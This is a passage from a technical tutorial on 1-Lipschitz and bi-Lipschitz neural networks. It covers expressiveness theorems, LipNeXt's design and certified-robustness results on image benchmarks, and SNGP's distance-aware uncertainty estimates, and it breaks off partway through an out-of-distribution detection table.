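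Activations that compare units avoid the limit, but MaxMin needs many layers to do so. It compares two values at a time, so finding the largest of d values takes about log₂ d rounds of comparison. Zhang and colleagues prove that ten layers are still too few for 784 inputs, however wide the layers are. For arbitrary yes-or-no functions of d inputs, the required depth grows in proportion to d. In networks whose units output the ℓ∞ distance between their input and a learned point, two layers can represent any yes-or-no function of inputs that are 0 or 1. After training on MNIST, a generalised version of this distance network had a certified robust accuracy of 93.4% for perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel, while a GroupSort network's was trivial.

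### A zigzag that MaxMin can't represent

For Euclidean distance, the usual constraint is that every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, show that MaxMin networks with this constraint can't represent a certain zigzag function of one variable. The function rises with slope 1 up to x = −½, falls with slope −1 until x = ½, and then rises with slope 1. Its absolute value is everywhere the distance to the nearest of its zeros, −1, 0 and 1, so it is the signed distance function of a classifier whose predicted class changes at those three points.

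The zigzag equals max(x − 1, min(−x, x + 1)), and MaxMin computes maxima and minima directly. However, the formula uses x three times, and copying x into three units multiplies Euclidean distances by √3, which breaks the constraint. In ℓ∞ distance, the copying leaves distances unchanged, because the largest change is still the change in x.

The theorem covers every activation made of two straight pieces, including ReLU and the absolute value. To avoid this limit, Prach and Lampert use the zigzag itself as an activation, with corners that the network learns. They prove that networks with this N-activation can represent every 1-Lipschitz function of one variable made of finitely many straight pieces. In certified image classification, though, they describe it only as a competitive replacement for MaxMin. They had hoped for a larger improvement because fitting the training data seemed to be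 the harder part for 1-Lipschitz networks. Their later result on CIFAR-10 may explain why the extra expressiveness helped so little.

A MaxMin network can't represent the zigzag, but it can still give the right labels by representing the zigzag divided by 3. This function has the same sign as the zigzag everywhere, but the margin is again smaller, so the certified radius is a third as large.

### Networks that can approximate every Lipschitz function

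Some architectures have no such limit. The main tool for proving this is a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem by Anil, Lucas and Grosse, which Brau and colleagues summarise. It concerns a family of L-Lipschitz functions on a compact metric space, such as the set of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The family must satisfy two conditions:

- The maximum and the minimum of any two functions in the family are also in the family.
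- For any two points x and y, and any two values that differ by at most L · d(x, y), some function in the family takes those values at x and y.

The family can then approximate every L-Lipschitz function as closely as desired. Given a target function and a small error ε, we choose, for every pair of points x and y, a member of the family that matches the target at both. For a fixed x, each chosen function is below the target plus ε near its own y, and by compactness finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the space. The minimum of the corresponding functions is therefore below the target plus ε everywhere, and it still matches the target at x. Taking the maximum of these minima over finitely many points x gives a function within ε of the target everywhere.

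Sorting activations supply the maxima and minima. Anil and colleagues used this to prove that GroupSort networks can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function. Their proof constrains the weights in a way suited to ℓ∞ distance, where copying a value doesn't increase the distance between inputs. Brau and colleagues warn that the result doesn't immediately transfer to Euclidean constraints, and the zigzag is a counterexample for MaxMin networks with spectral norm constraints.

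Residual networks offer another way out. In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025), Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb study layers that subtract a correction from their input. A common layer of this type computes

x − (2/‖P‖²) · Pᵀ ReLU(Px + b),

where P is a weight matrix with spectral norm ‖P‖ and transpose Pᵀ. The whole layer is 1-Lipschitz, although adding up separate bounds for its two terms would suggest a constant of 3. With a single input, P = 1 and b = 0, it computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which is exactly −|x|. One residual layer thus represents, up to sign, the function that plain 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks can't.

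Murari and coauthors prove that 1-Lipschitz residual ReLU networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Their first proof allows any width and depth. Their second keeps the width fixed and adds constrained linear layers between the residual ones. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* also extends the result to several outputs, a case that Brau and colleagues describe as unknown. These results don't contradict the zigzag theorem, because that theorem assumes that each weight matrix satisfies the constraint by itself.

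### The number of parameters needed to fit noise

Approximation theorems allow networks of any size. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a lower limit on the size a network needs if it is to fit noisy data smoothly. With n training examples, d input dimensions and p parameters, any network that fits the data more closely than the noise should allow has a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

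√(nd / p),

ignoring constants and logarithms, and measuring inputs on a scale where typical ones are about 1 apart. A constant that stays near 1 therefore needs about nd parameters, which is d times as many as there are examples.

The proof relies on three assumptions. The labels must contain noise that the input doesn't determine. Small changes in the parameters must change the network's function only slightly, and the parameters can't be extremely large. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost all of them. This holds, for example, for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and the law also allows mixtures of such distributions.

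Under isoperimetry, a smooth function is nearly constant over most inputs, so it is very unlikely to match random noise at n of them. For a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability is about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so p must be about nd/L² for one of them to fit the noise. Solving for L gives the formula L ≈ √(nd/p).

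MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. The distance construction also has to store about 47 million numbers, one for each pixel of each training image. A network with only 60,000 parameters, one per image, would need a Lipschitz constant of about √784 = 28 to fit noisy labels.

Béthune and colleagues' network fitted random labels with about 4.3 million parameters, while nd for its data was 154 million. This is compatible with the law because the network's labels changed very steeply on the scale of the data. Its certified radius of 0.14 is a small fraction of the distance between typical images.

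It is less clear how much the law limits image classifiers. Photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry, and the law gives no bound when the labels are noise-free. Prach and Lampert set this line of work aside in their paper on activations because they want a classifier that does well on new images, which doesn't require fitting the noise in its training labels.

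## LipNeXt and the accuracy of certified image classifiers

LipNeXt, a 1-Lipschitz image classifier from January 2026, has the highest certified robust accuracy of any such network in most of the standard tests. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with up to two billion parameters, over 20 times as many as LipNeXt's strongest predecessor on ImageNet. LipNeXt is the newest image classifier in the October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues, so its results are the best available measure of how much a Lipschitz constraint reduces accuracy in practice.

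### Weights that stay orthogonal

LipNeXt keeps its main weight matrices orthogonal, so they preserve the size of any difference between images. An ordinary training step subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights, and the result is generally no longer orthogonal. Most earlier methods compute an orthogonal matrix from a second, unconstrained matrix at every step, which is slow. LipNeXt instead multiplies the current matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal because the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal.

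To find the rotation, the training program removes the part of the gradient that would stretch or shrink distances. The rest gives a skew-symmetric matrix A, in which the entry in row i, column j is the negative of the entry in row j, column i. Its exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, is exactly orthogonal. In two dimensions, A has rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), and exp(A) is a rotation by the angle a.

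Computing the whole series takes a lot of computation for large matrices. But training steps in large networks are small, so Hu and colleagues stop after A²/2 when the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, and add one or two more terms for somewhat larger steps. In two dimensions, a norm of 0.05 corresponds to a rotation of 0.035 radians. Stopping after A would lengthen every vector by 0.06% per step, so over 10,000 steps vectors would grow by a factor of more than 500. Including A²/2 reduces the total growth to about 0.2%.

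At the end of each epoch, LipNeXt replaces every matrix with the closest orthogonal one to remove the remaining drift from orthogonality. Without this correction, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 73.2% to 72.3% at a radius of 36/255, the smallest radius in most tests. LipNeXt also trains with numbers that keep only two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of its Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole program.

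### What a distance-preserving convolution can do

The orthogonal matrices mix channels, the separate numbers that a layer stores at each position in the image. A classifier also has to combine information from neighbouring positions, usually with convolutions. Hu and colleagues consider a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the edges and moves one pixel at a time. They prove that it preserves all Euclidean distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, which must be 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and reverse its sign, so it does not combine values from different positions.

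A convolution that preserves lengths turns an image with a single pixel of value 1 into a copy of its kernel, so the squares of the kernel's entries must add up to 1. Two such images with their pixels in different places are perpendicular, and a linear map that preserves lengths also preserves angles, so any two shifted copies of the kernel must be perpendicular. Now suppose the kernel is a row of numbers with more than one non-zero entry, where the first is a and the last is b, s places further on. If we shift one copy by s places, the non-zero entries overlap only where a meets b. The inner product of the two copies is then ab, which isn't zero, so they aren't perpendicular. The kernel can therefore have only one non-zero entry. The same argument works in two dimensions if we read the kernel row by row.

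The argument holds only if the image is large enough that the copies don't also overlap around the edge, which for a k × k kernel means at least 2k − 1 pixels on each side. The published theorem omits this condition, but on a ring of three pixels the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) is an exception, because it also preserves every distance. The exception hardly matters for real images, since five pixels on each side are enough for a 3 × 3 kernel.

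The theorem rules out some of the most basic image filters. The kernel (½, ½), which averages neighbouring pixels, turns one-pixel black and white stripes into flat grey. The kernel (½, −½), which detects edges, returns zero for a flat image of any brightness.

A network with several channels can use both an averaging filter and an edge detector, as long as one channel keeps what another loses. In each block, LipNeXt rotates the channels, shifts a sixteenth of them by one pixel in each of four directions, leaves the rest in place and rotates back. Suppose the first of two channels contains a row of pixels a and the second contains only zeros. A rotation by 45° puts a/√2 in both. Shifting the first channel changes it to a′/√2, where a′ is the shifted row. Rotating back gives (a + a′)/2 in the first channel and (a − a′)/2 in the second. The first is an average of neighbouring pixels, the second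 is an edge detector, and together they have the same length as a.

The shifts have no learnable weights, but removing them lowers certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel gives only 67.4%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where each feature came from.

### Absolute values and pooling

After the shift, the block multiplies the channels by another orthogonal matrix, adds an offset, and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. This activation is 1-Lipschitz and preserves the length of every vector, but it maps some different inputs to the same output, since 2 and −2 both become 2.

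Taking the absolute value of half the channels can do the same as MaxMin. A rotation turns the pair (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first entry and rotating back gives the larger of x₁ and x₂, followed by the smaller. The choice between the two activations makes little difference in LipNeXt. With MaxMin, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 is 72.7%, half a point lower than with the default absolute value.

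Before computing the final scores, LipNeXt reduces each channel to a single number by taking the Euclidean norm of its values over all positions. For example, values of 3 and 4 at two positions become 5. By the triangle inequality, the norm changes by no more than the Euclidean distance between the old and new values, so this step is 1-Lipschitz. A plain average is also 1-Lipschitz, but over 64 positions it would reduce a channel of equal values to an eighth of its norm.

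### Losses that reward a margin

These layers guarantee a Lipschitz constant, but training still has to produce large margins. To certify a radius of 36/255, or 0.141, a 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of √2 × 0.141 ≈ 0.2. The simplest suitable loss is the hinge loss, which equals 0.2 minus the margin, or zero once the margin exceeds 0.2. A smoother alternative subtracts 0.2 from the correct class's score and then applies cross-entropy.

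LipNeXt uses a loss called EMMA, from *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023). EMMA raises each wrong class's score by the most it could gain on the correct class within the target radius, but never past a tie with the correct class, and then applies cross-entropy. Suppose the correct class scores 1.0, three wrong classes score 1.1, 0.9 and 0.3, and the full increase is 0.2. EMMA leaves 1.1 unchanged, raises 0.9 to 1.0 and raises 0.3 to 0.5. Early in training, when many predictions are wrong, it therefore behaves much like ordinary cross-entropy, and the required margin grows as the predictions become correct.

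The loss that EMMA replaced penalised only the closest wrong class. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, that class changed between epochs for more than 30% of the images early in training, so progress against one class could undo progress against another. EMMA raised certified robust accuracy from 28.8% to 30.3% on Tiny-ImageNet and from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

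The same paper introduced LiResNet, the first network with deterministic certificates on ImageNet. Each of its blocks adds a convolution's output to the block's input without applying an activation, so the block is a single linear map and power iteration can estimate its norm directly. Bounding the two parts separately would give a looser bound. For example, if the convolution multiplies its input by −½, the separate bounds add up to 1.5, but the block's norm is only 0.5.

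LipNeXt's other main rival is BRONet, introduced in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Its convolutions apply a reflection to the channels at each spatial frequency, which makes them exactly orthogonal but requires complex numbers. Its loss subtracts an offset from the correct class's score and multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)⁵, where p is the resulting probability of the correct class. This factor is 0.03 at p = 0.5 and 0.00001 at p = 0.9, so images with comfortable margins have almost no influence on training.

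### Accuracy on four data sets

The table below compares the three networks with and without extra training images from a generative model. The unconstrained figures for the three smaller data sets come from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023), which retrained only the last layer of a network pretrained on 940 million photographs. For ImageNet, they come from the ordinary ResNet-18 that Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues compared with their invertible network. Better unconstrained classifiers exist, so these figures understate the gap. The LiResNet is the improved version from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*. Lai and colleagues retrained it for ImageNet and for the rows without generated images.

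| Data set and network | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Unconstrained | 94% | – | – | – |
| LiResNet | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LiResNet, generated images | 87.0% | 78.1% | 66.6% | 53.5% |
| BRONet, generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
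| LipNeXt, generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | |
| Unconstrained | 86% | – | – | – |
| LiResNet | 53.0% | 40.2% | 28.3% | 19.2% |
| BRONet | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| LipNeXt | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| LiResNet, generated images | 62.1% | 50.1% | 38.5% | 29.0% |
| BRONet, generated images | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
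| **Tiny-ImageNet** | | | | |
| Unconstrained | 82% | – | – | – |
| LiResNet | 40.9% | 26.2% | 15.7% | 8.9% |
| BRONet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| LiResNet, generated images | 48.4% | 37.0% | 26.8% | 18.6% |
| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| Unconstrained (ResNet-18) | 69.6% | – | – | – |
| LiResNet | 47.3% | 35.3% | 25.1% | 16.9% |
| BRONet | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |
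| LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |
| LiResNet, generated images | 50.9% | 38.4% | 27.6% | 18.9% |
| BRONet, generated images | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the constraint now lowers ordinary accuracy only slightly, since LipNeXt is within about a point of the unconstrained classifier. The gap is still more than 20 points on CIFAR-100, although pretraining gives the unconstrained classifier an advantage there. On ImageNet, LipNeXt with two billion parameters is about 13 points less accurate than a ResNet-18, which has about 12 million.

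Accuracy is much lower at larger radii. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for a radius of 1 on ImageNet. It had an accuracy of 41.0% and a certified robust accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for a much smaller LiResNet. The large number of classes is part of the difficulty. A one-billion-parameter LipNeXt certified 30.0% of images at this radius with only 400 of the ImageNet classes, and 21.1% with all 1,000.

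Some images go uncertified because the bounds are loose. Lai and colleagues attacked a medium-sized BRONet on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. At a radius of 108/255, the network had certified 40.4% of the images but still classified 62.6% correctly under attack. The true robust accuracy lies between the two. Randomised smoothing also certifies more images than LiResNet, though its guarantee is only probabilistic. At a radius of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, its best result in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* is 79.3%, against 69.5% for LiResNet.

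### Architecture, loss, data and scale

On CIFAR-10, certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255 rose by 11.9 points, from 69.8% for LiResNet without generated images to 81.7% for the largest LipNeXt with them. Replacing LiResNet with a LipNeXt of similar size accounts for 1.4 points of the gain. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters adds 2.0, generated images add 6.0, and then doubling the network's size adds 2.5. Generated images contributed the most, though the shares would differ somewhat if the steps were taken in another order.

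Enlarging a model without adding training data can lower its certified accuracy. Without generated data, the 64-million-parameter LipNeXt certified 45.9% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 108/255, while the 256-million-parameter version certified only 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting. An older network certified 49.0% at the same radius, although its accuracy is only 71.6%.

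The loss matters more on harder data sets. On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues raised LiResNet's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 2.3 points, from 35.3%. Their new loss added 1.3 points, and the reflection layers and a pooling step like LipNeXt's added half a point each. On CIFAR-10, the same loss added 0.4 points for the large BRONet.

Widening LipNeXt's layers improves certified robust accuracy more reliably than adding layers. With 400 ImageNet classes and a radius of 1, quadrupling the width raised this accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with about 16 times as many parameters. Going from 8 to 32 layers raised it from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 128 layers reached only 26.8%.

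On the full ImageNet data set, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of an 86-million-parameter BRONet trained with two million generated images. Those images raised BRONet's result by 3.1 points. Hu and colleagues did not use generated images on ImageNet, so LipNeXt could well improve if trained with them.

Generated images help even though the generator learns from the same training set. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, LiResNet reached 69.2% on CIFAR-10 with real images only, 75.4% with generated images only, and 78.1% with three generated images for every real one. The paper attributes the gain to generated images being easier to classify on average, so the network wastes less capacity on outliers. The method also uses some outside knowledge, because a classifier pretrained on 940 million photographs removes the worst fifth of the generated images.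 *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that longer training helped most consistently, and predicts that adding generated data stops helping once there is enough to close the gap between training and test accuracy.

Adding real training images seems to improve certified accuracy more than adding computation. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of the CIFAR-10 training set, using proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets to keep total computation constant. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255. More computation on the same data helped much less. After long training, fully connected networks did about as well as convolutional ones.

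Lai and colleagues' four million generated images, 80 times the number in the CIFAR-10 training set, raised LiResNet's result by only 8.3 points. At 5 points per doubling, the gain would have been more than 30 points. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because the trend has to flatten as accuracy approaches 100%, as it already does on MNIST.

Prach and Lampert suggest that the trend is logarithmic because the distance from a test image to the closest training image falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training images. They estimate that reducing this distance to about 1 on CIFAR-10 would take at least 10³¹ images. A nearest-neighbour classifier with robust guarantees is therefore impractical, and a network has to learn a rule that needs fewer images than comparing pixel distances does.

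### Certified radii in pixels

Multiplying a radius by 255 converts it to brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255. A radius of 36/255 allows any change to an image as long as the squares of the changes to its individual values, measured in levels, add up to at most 36² = 1,296. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that could mean changing 1,296 values by one level each or a single value by 36 levels. A change spread evenly over the whole image could alter each value by at most 36/√3,072, or about 0.65 of a level.

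| Image size | Radius | Levels per value, spread evenly | Levels per colour, in one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR (32 × 32) | 36/255 | 0.65 | 21 |
| CIFAR (32 × 32) | 72/255 | 1.30 | 42 |
| CIFAR (32 × 32) | 108/255 | 1.95 | 62 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (64 × 64) | 36/255 | 0.32 | 21 |
| ImageNet (224 × 224) | 36/255 | 0.09 | 21 |
| ImageNet (224 × 224) | 1 | 0.66 | 147 |

A radius of 1 on an ImageNet photograph allows about the same change per value as a radius of 36/255 on a CIFAR-10 image. The usual ImageNet radius of 36/255 allows about one-seventh as much.

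On CIFAR-10, a certificate at radius 36/255 covers any change of up to half a level per value, including any error from rounding to whole levels. On a 224 × 224 photograph, rounding errors spread evenly between −½ and ½ a level typically move the image by 112/255, which is about three times the usual radius of 36/255 but within a radius of 1.

Very mild changes can still fall outside the certified radii. Raising every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by one level exceeds the smallest radius in the table, and raising them by two exceeds the largest. On an ImageNet photograph, a one-level change moves the image a distance of 1.52.

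For nearly all photographs, though, these radii are too small to allow the changes of meaning seen on MNIST. Even the largest CIFAR-10 radius, 0.42, is about a quarter of the 1.74 at which raters in a study by Bartoldson and colleagues misread some images. But the certificates don't show that a label is correct. On ImageNet, LipNeXt certifies the correct label at a radius of 36/255 for only 41.2% of images.

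## SNGP: two-sided distance bounds for uncertainty estimates

A certified radius guarantees that changes to an image within that radius won't change the prediction, but it doesn't show whether the image belongs to any of the classifier's classes. A network trained on CIFAR-10 returns ten class scores even for a photograph of a house number, and one may well be much higher than the rest. The main use of bi-Lipschitz bounds in classifiers is to lower confidence on such out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

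Overconfidence has two causes. One is the output layer, which is usually linear, so confidence depends on the distance to the decision boundary rather than to the training data. Suppose a classifier has a single feature h, training examples at h = 1 and h = −1, and a score of 3h for class A. At h = 1, its probability for A is 95%. At h = 10, far from every example, it is practically 100%. The other cause is feature collapse, which no output layer can undo, however it measures distance.

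In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) proposed the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) as a remedy for both causes. Liu and colleagues extended the work in 2022.

### Distance awareness

A classifier is distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty rises with the distance between the input and the training data. Liu and colleagues define that distance as an average over the training data, which has odd consequences if taken literally. If half the training data lie at 0 and half at 10, the point 5 is on average as far from the data as 0 and 10 are, even though no data lie there. Their method avoids this problem because its uncertainty depends mainly on the closest training examples.

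The SNGP paper justifies distance awareness with a worst-case argument. Training data contain no information about the right answer for an unfamiliar input, so the safest prediction gives every class the same probability. The Brier score, where lower is better, illustrates this. It is the sum of the squared errors in the predicted probabilities. With two classes, predicting 50% for each gives a score of 0.5 whichever class is right. Predicting 90% and 10% gives 0.02 if the favoured class is right but 1.62 if it is wrong.

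The best overall prediction is then a weighted average of the network's answer and a uniform distribution over the classes, where the weight on the network's answer is the chance that the input is of a familiar kind. If a ten-class network gives "cat" 95%, and that chance is 40%, the average gives "cat" 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 10% = 44%. To compute this average, a classifier needs some estimate of how familiar the input is.

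Liu and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the correct answer for an unfamiliar input could be anything. But a pickup truck is an unfamiliar input for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and "truck" is still a sensible answer. They acknowledge this exception and leave it outside their analysis.

### DUQ and its gradient penalty

Joost van Amersfoort and coauthors had introduced a distance-based method, Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), earlier in 2020. DUQ replaces the linear output layer with one central point per class in feature space. Its confidence falls as an image's features move away from the nearest of these points.

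To prevent feature collapse, DUQ adds a two-sided gradient penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows as the length of the output's gradient with respect to the image moves away from 1, so it discourages functions that are too steep or too flat. It doesn't guarantee a lower Lipschitz bound. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, yet it gives the same output for all inputs with the same x₁.

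Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty is poorly suited to residual networks. A residual block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. In one dimension, the block's slope is 1 + g′(x), and the easiest way to keep the slope at 1 is to make g constant, so the block does almost nothing. In their experiments, DUQ's accuracy was 1.3 points below an ordinary network's on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

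DUQ does better in more recent comparisons. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested it on active learning, in which a network repeatedly chooses the images that people should label next. They started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds. With a single network, DUQ performed almost as well as ensembles, which average several separately trained networks. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still regard ensembles as the gold standard, but they rank DUQ in the top tier for OOD detection with little compute.

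### Bounds for a residual block

SNGP gets its lower bound from the structure of residual blocks. Let h(x) = x + g(x), and let g have Lipschitz constant α. By the triangle inequality,

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α) · ‖x − x′‖.

For the other direction, x − x′ equals h(x) − h(x′) minus g(x) − g(x′). The triangle inequality then gives

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ + α · ‖x − x′‖,

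and moving the last term to the left gives

(1 − α) · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

g can cancel at most a share α of the difference between two inputs, so the block preserves at least a share 1 − α. Neither bound can be improved in general, because g(x) = αx attains the upper one and g(x) = −αx attains the lower one. At α = 1 the lower bound is zero, and g(x) = −x makes the block output zero for every input.

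Over several blocks the factors multiply. Ten blocks give (1 − α)¹⁰ below and (1 + α)¹⁰ above:

| α | Smallest factor after ten blocks | Largest factor after ten blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 (10⁻¹⁰) | 613 |

At α = 0.9, two images 10 apart must have features at least 10⁻⁹ apart. This bound is positive, but ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so rounding could erase the difference. The theorem doesn't guarantee more than this, though a real network may preserve far more, because the worst case requires every block to cancel 90% of the difference that reaches it.

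At α = 0.1 the bounds are tight enough to be useful, but each block can hardly change its input. As α approaches zero, g approaches a constant and the block approaches the identity map plus a fixed shift. With a linear output layer, the whole network would then be little more than a linear classifier of raw pixels. A stronger distance guarantee therefore limits the network's ability to learn useful features.

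### Choosing the cap

SNGP limits α by using spectral normalisation to cap each layer's spectral norm at c. If g contains two layers, their caps multiply, so c = 0.95 gives α of at most about 0.90.

Liu and colleagues recommend trying values of the cap c such as 0.9, 0.95, 1 and 2, and keeping the smallest that doesn't reduce the network's accuracy. For fully connected layers, a cap between 0.95 and 1 was enough. Convolutions needed much larger values, so they used c = 6 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and c = 10 for a network that classifies DNA.

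They suggest two reasons. Their normalisation doesn't control a convolution's true spectral norm precisely, and other parts of the network can change the norm afterwards. Batch normalisation, for example, divides each feature by its standard deviation over a batch of images. If the standard deviation is 0.1, this division multiplies every difference in the feature by ten. The nominal cap may therefore be a poor measure of how far a block stretches distances.

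With c = 6, the theorem no longer supplies a lower bound. Two layers could together have a Lipschitz constant of 36, and a constant of 1 is enough to allow the correction g(x) = −x, which makes the block's output zero for every input. Liu and colleagues point out that α < 1 is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the correction g(x) = 2x has α = 2, and the block triples all distances. They leave open whether networks with loose caps preserve distances by some other mechanism. The theorem also assumes that a block's output has as many dimensions as its input, and the lower bound fails for blocks that downsample, whatever the cap.

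### The Gaussian-process output layer

SNGP replaces the linear output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. A Gaussian process starts from the assumption that images with similar features should have similar scores. SNGP sets the correlation between two scores to

k = exp(−d²/2),

where d is the Euclidean distance between the images' features. Learning the score of a training image then reduces the uncertainty about the scores of images near it. With one training image whose score is known exactly, the variance that remains elsewhere is 1 − k²:

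| Feature distance d | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.9999 |

The variance rises with feature distance, but almost all of the rise happens within the first two units, so the variance is practically the same at 3 units as at 300. The scale of the features therefore matters, though Liu and colleagues found that the kernel's length scale had little effect on results, probably because training adjusts the features to fit it.

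An exact Gaussian process for CIFAR-10 would have to invert a matrix with 50,000 rows and columns, one for each training image. SNGP avoids this by turning an image's features h into 1,024 new numbers of the form

√(2/1024) · cos(w · h + b),

with random w and b that stay fixed during training. Call this list φ. The inner product of two images' lists is approximately k, because the average of cos(w · (h − h′)) over normally distributed w is exactly exp(−d²/2). Each class score is then a weighted sum of the numbers in φ, and the network learns the weights by ordinary training.

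In the last epoch, the program also records how well the training data determine these weights. For two classes, it starts from the identity matrix I and adds a term for every training image i:

Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability. The variance for a new image is φᵀΣφ. Suppose 5,000 training images have identical features and the network gives each of them 99%. Together they add 5,000 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 49.5 in the direction of their shared φ, so a new image with the same features has a variance of 1/50.5, or 0.02. If a new image's φ is perpendicular to every training image's, its variance is 1.

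Finally, SNGP divides the scores by √(1 + (π/8) · variance) before the softmax. The kernel amplitude, a tuned constant, sets the overall size of the variance. A two-class score of 4 gives 98% confidence with no variance and 79% with a variance of 20. Confidence depends on the distance to the decision boundary through the score and on the distance to the training data through the variance. Liu and colleagues consider both distances useful, since an image near the boundary is ambiguous and an image far from the data is unfamiliar.

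Far from all training data, the score also falls towards zero and the class probabilities become nearly equal, as the worst-case argument requires. The approximation is imperfect because the inner product of the lists for two unrelated images is typically about 0.03 from zero. In a one-dimensional test, this error appeared as ripples in regions without data.

SNGP adds a modest amount of computation. Liu and colleagues measured 6.3 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image for SNGP, compared with 3.9 for an ordinary network and 38.1 for an ensemble of ten.

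### Tests with two-dimensional data

Liu and colleagues trained 12-layer residual networks to separate two crescents of 500 points each in two dimensions, where uncertainty can be plotted at every point. Ensembles of ordinary networks were uncertain only near the decision boundary, and were confident about a separate cluster left out of training. Adding a Gaussian-process layer alone helped little, because uncertainty still depended mainly on distance from the boundary. When spectral normalisation was added too, uncertainty rose in all directions away from the data, much like that of an exact Gaussian process.

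The plots show variance for the Gaussian-process methods and class probability for the others, which favours SNGP somewhat. When the researchers plotted class probability for all methods, the boundary influenced SNGP more too. Euclidean distance is the natural distance for points in a plane, so this experiment can't show what happens when Euclidean distance doesn't match differences in meaning.

### Spectral normalisation and the output layer separately

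Liu and colleagues trained networks with neither change, with each alone and with both, to separate their effects. For images, they used a Wide ResNet and averaged the results of ten training runs. They also tested a network that classifies DNA from ten kinds of bacteria and should flag DNA from 60 others, mostly discovered later, as unfamiliar.

The table shows how well each network detects OOD inputs, measured by AUROC, with one minus the largest class probability as the uncertainty. AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, and lower is better.

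| Test | Neither | Spectral normalisation only | Gaussian process only | Both (SNGP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OOD detection (AUROC)** | | | | |
| CIFAR-10 network, SVHN images | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
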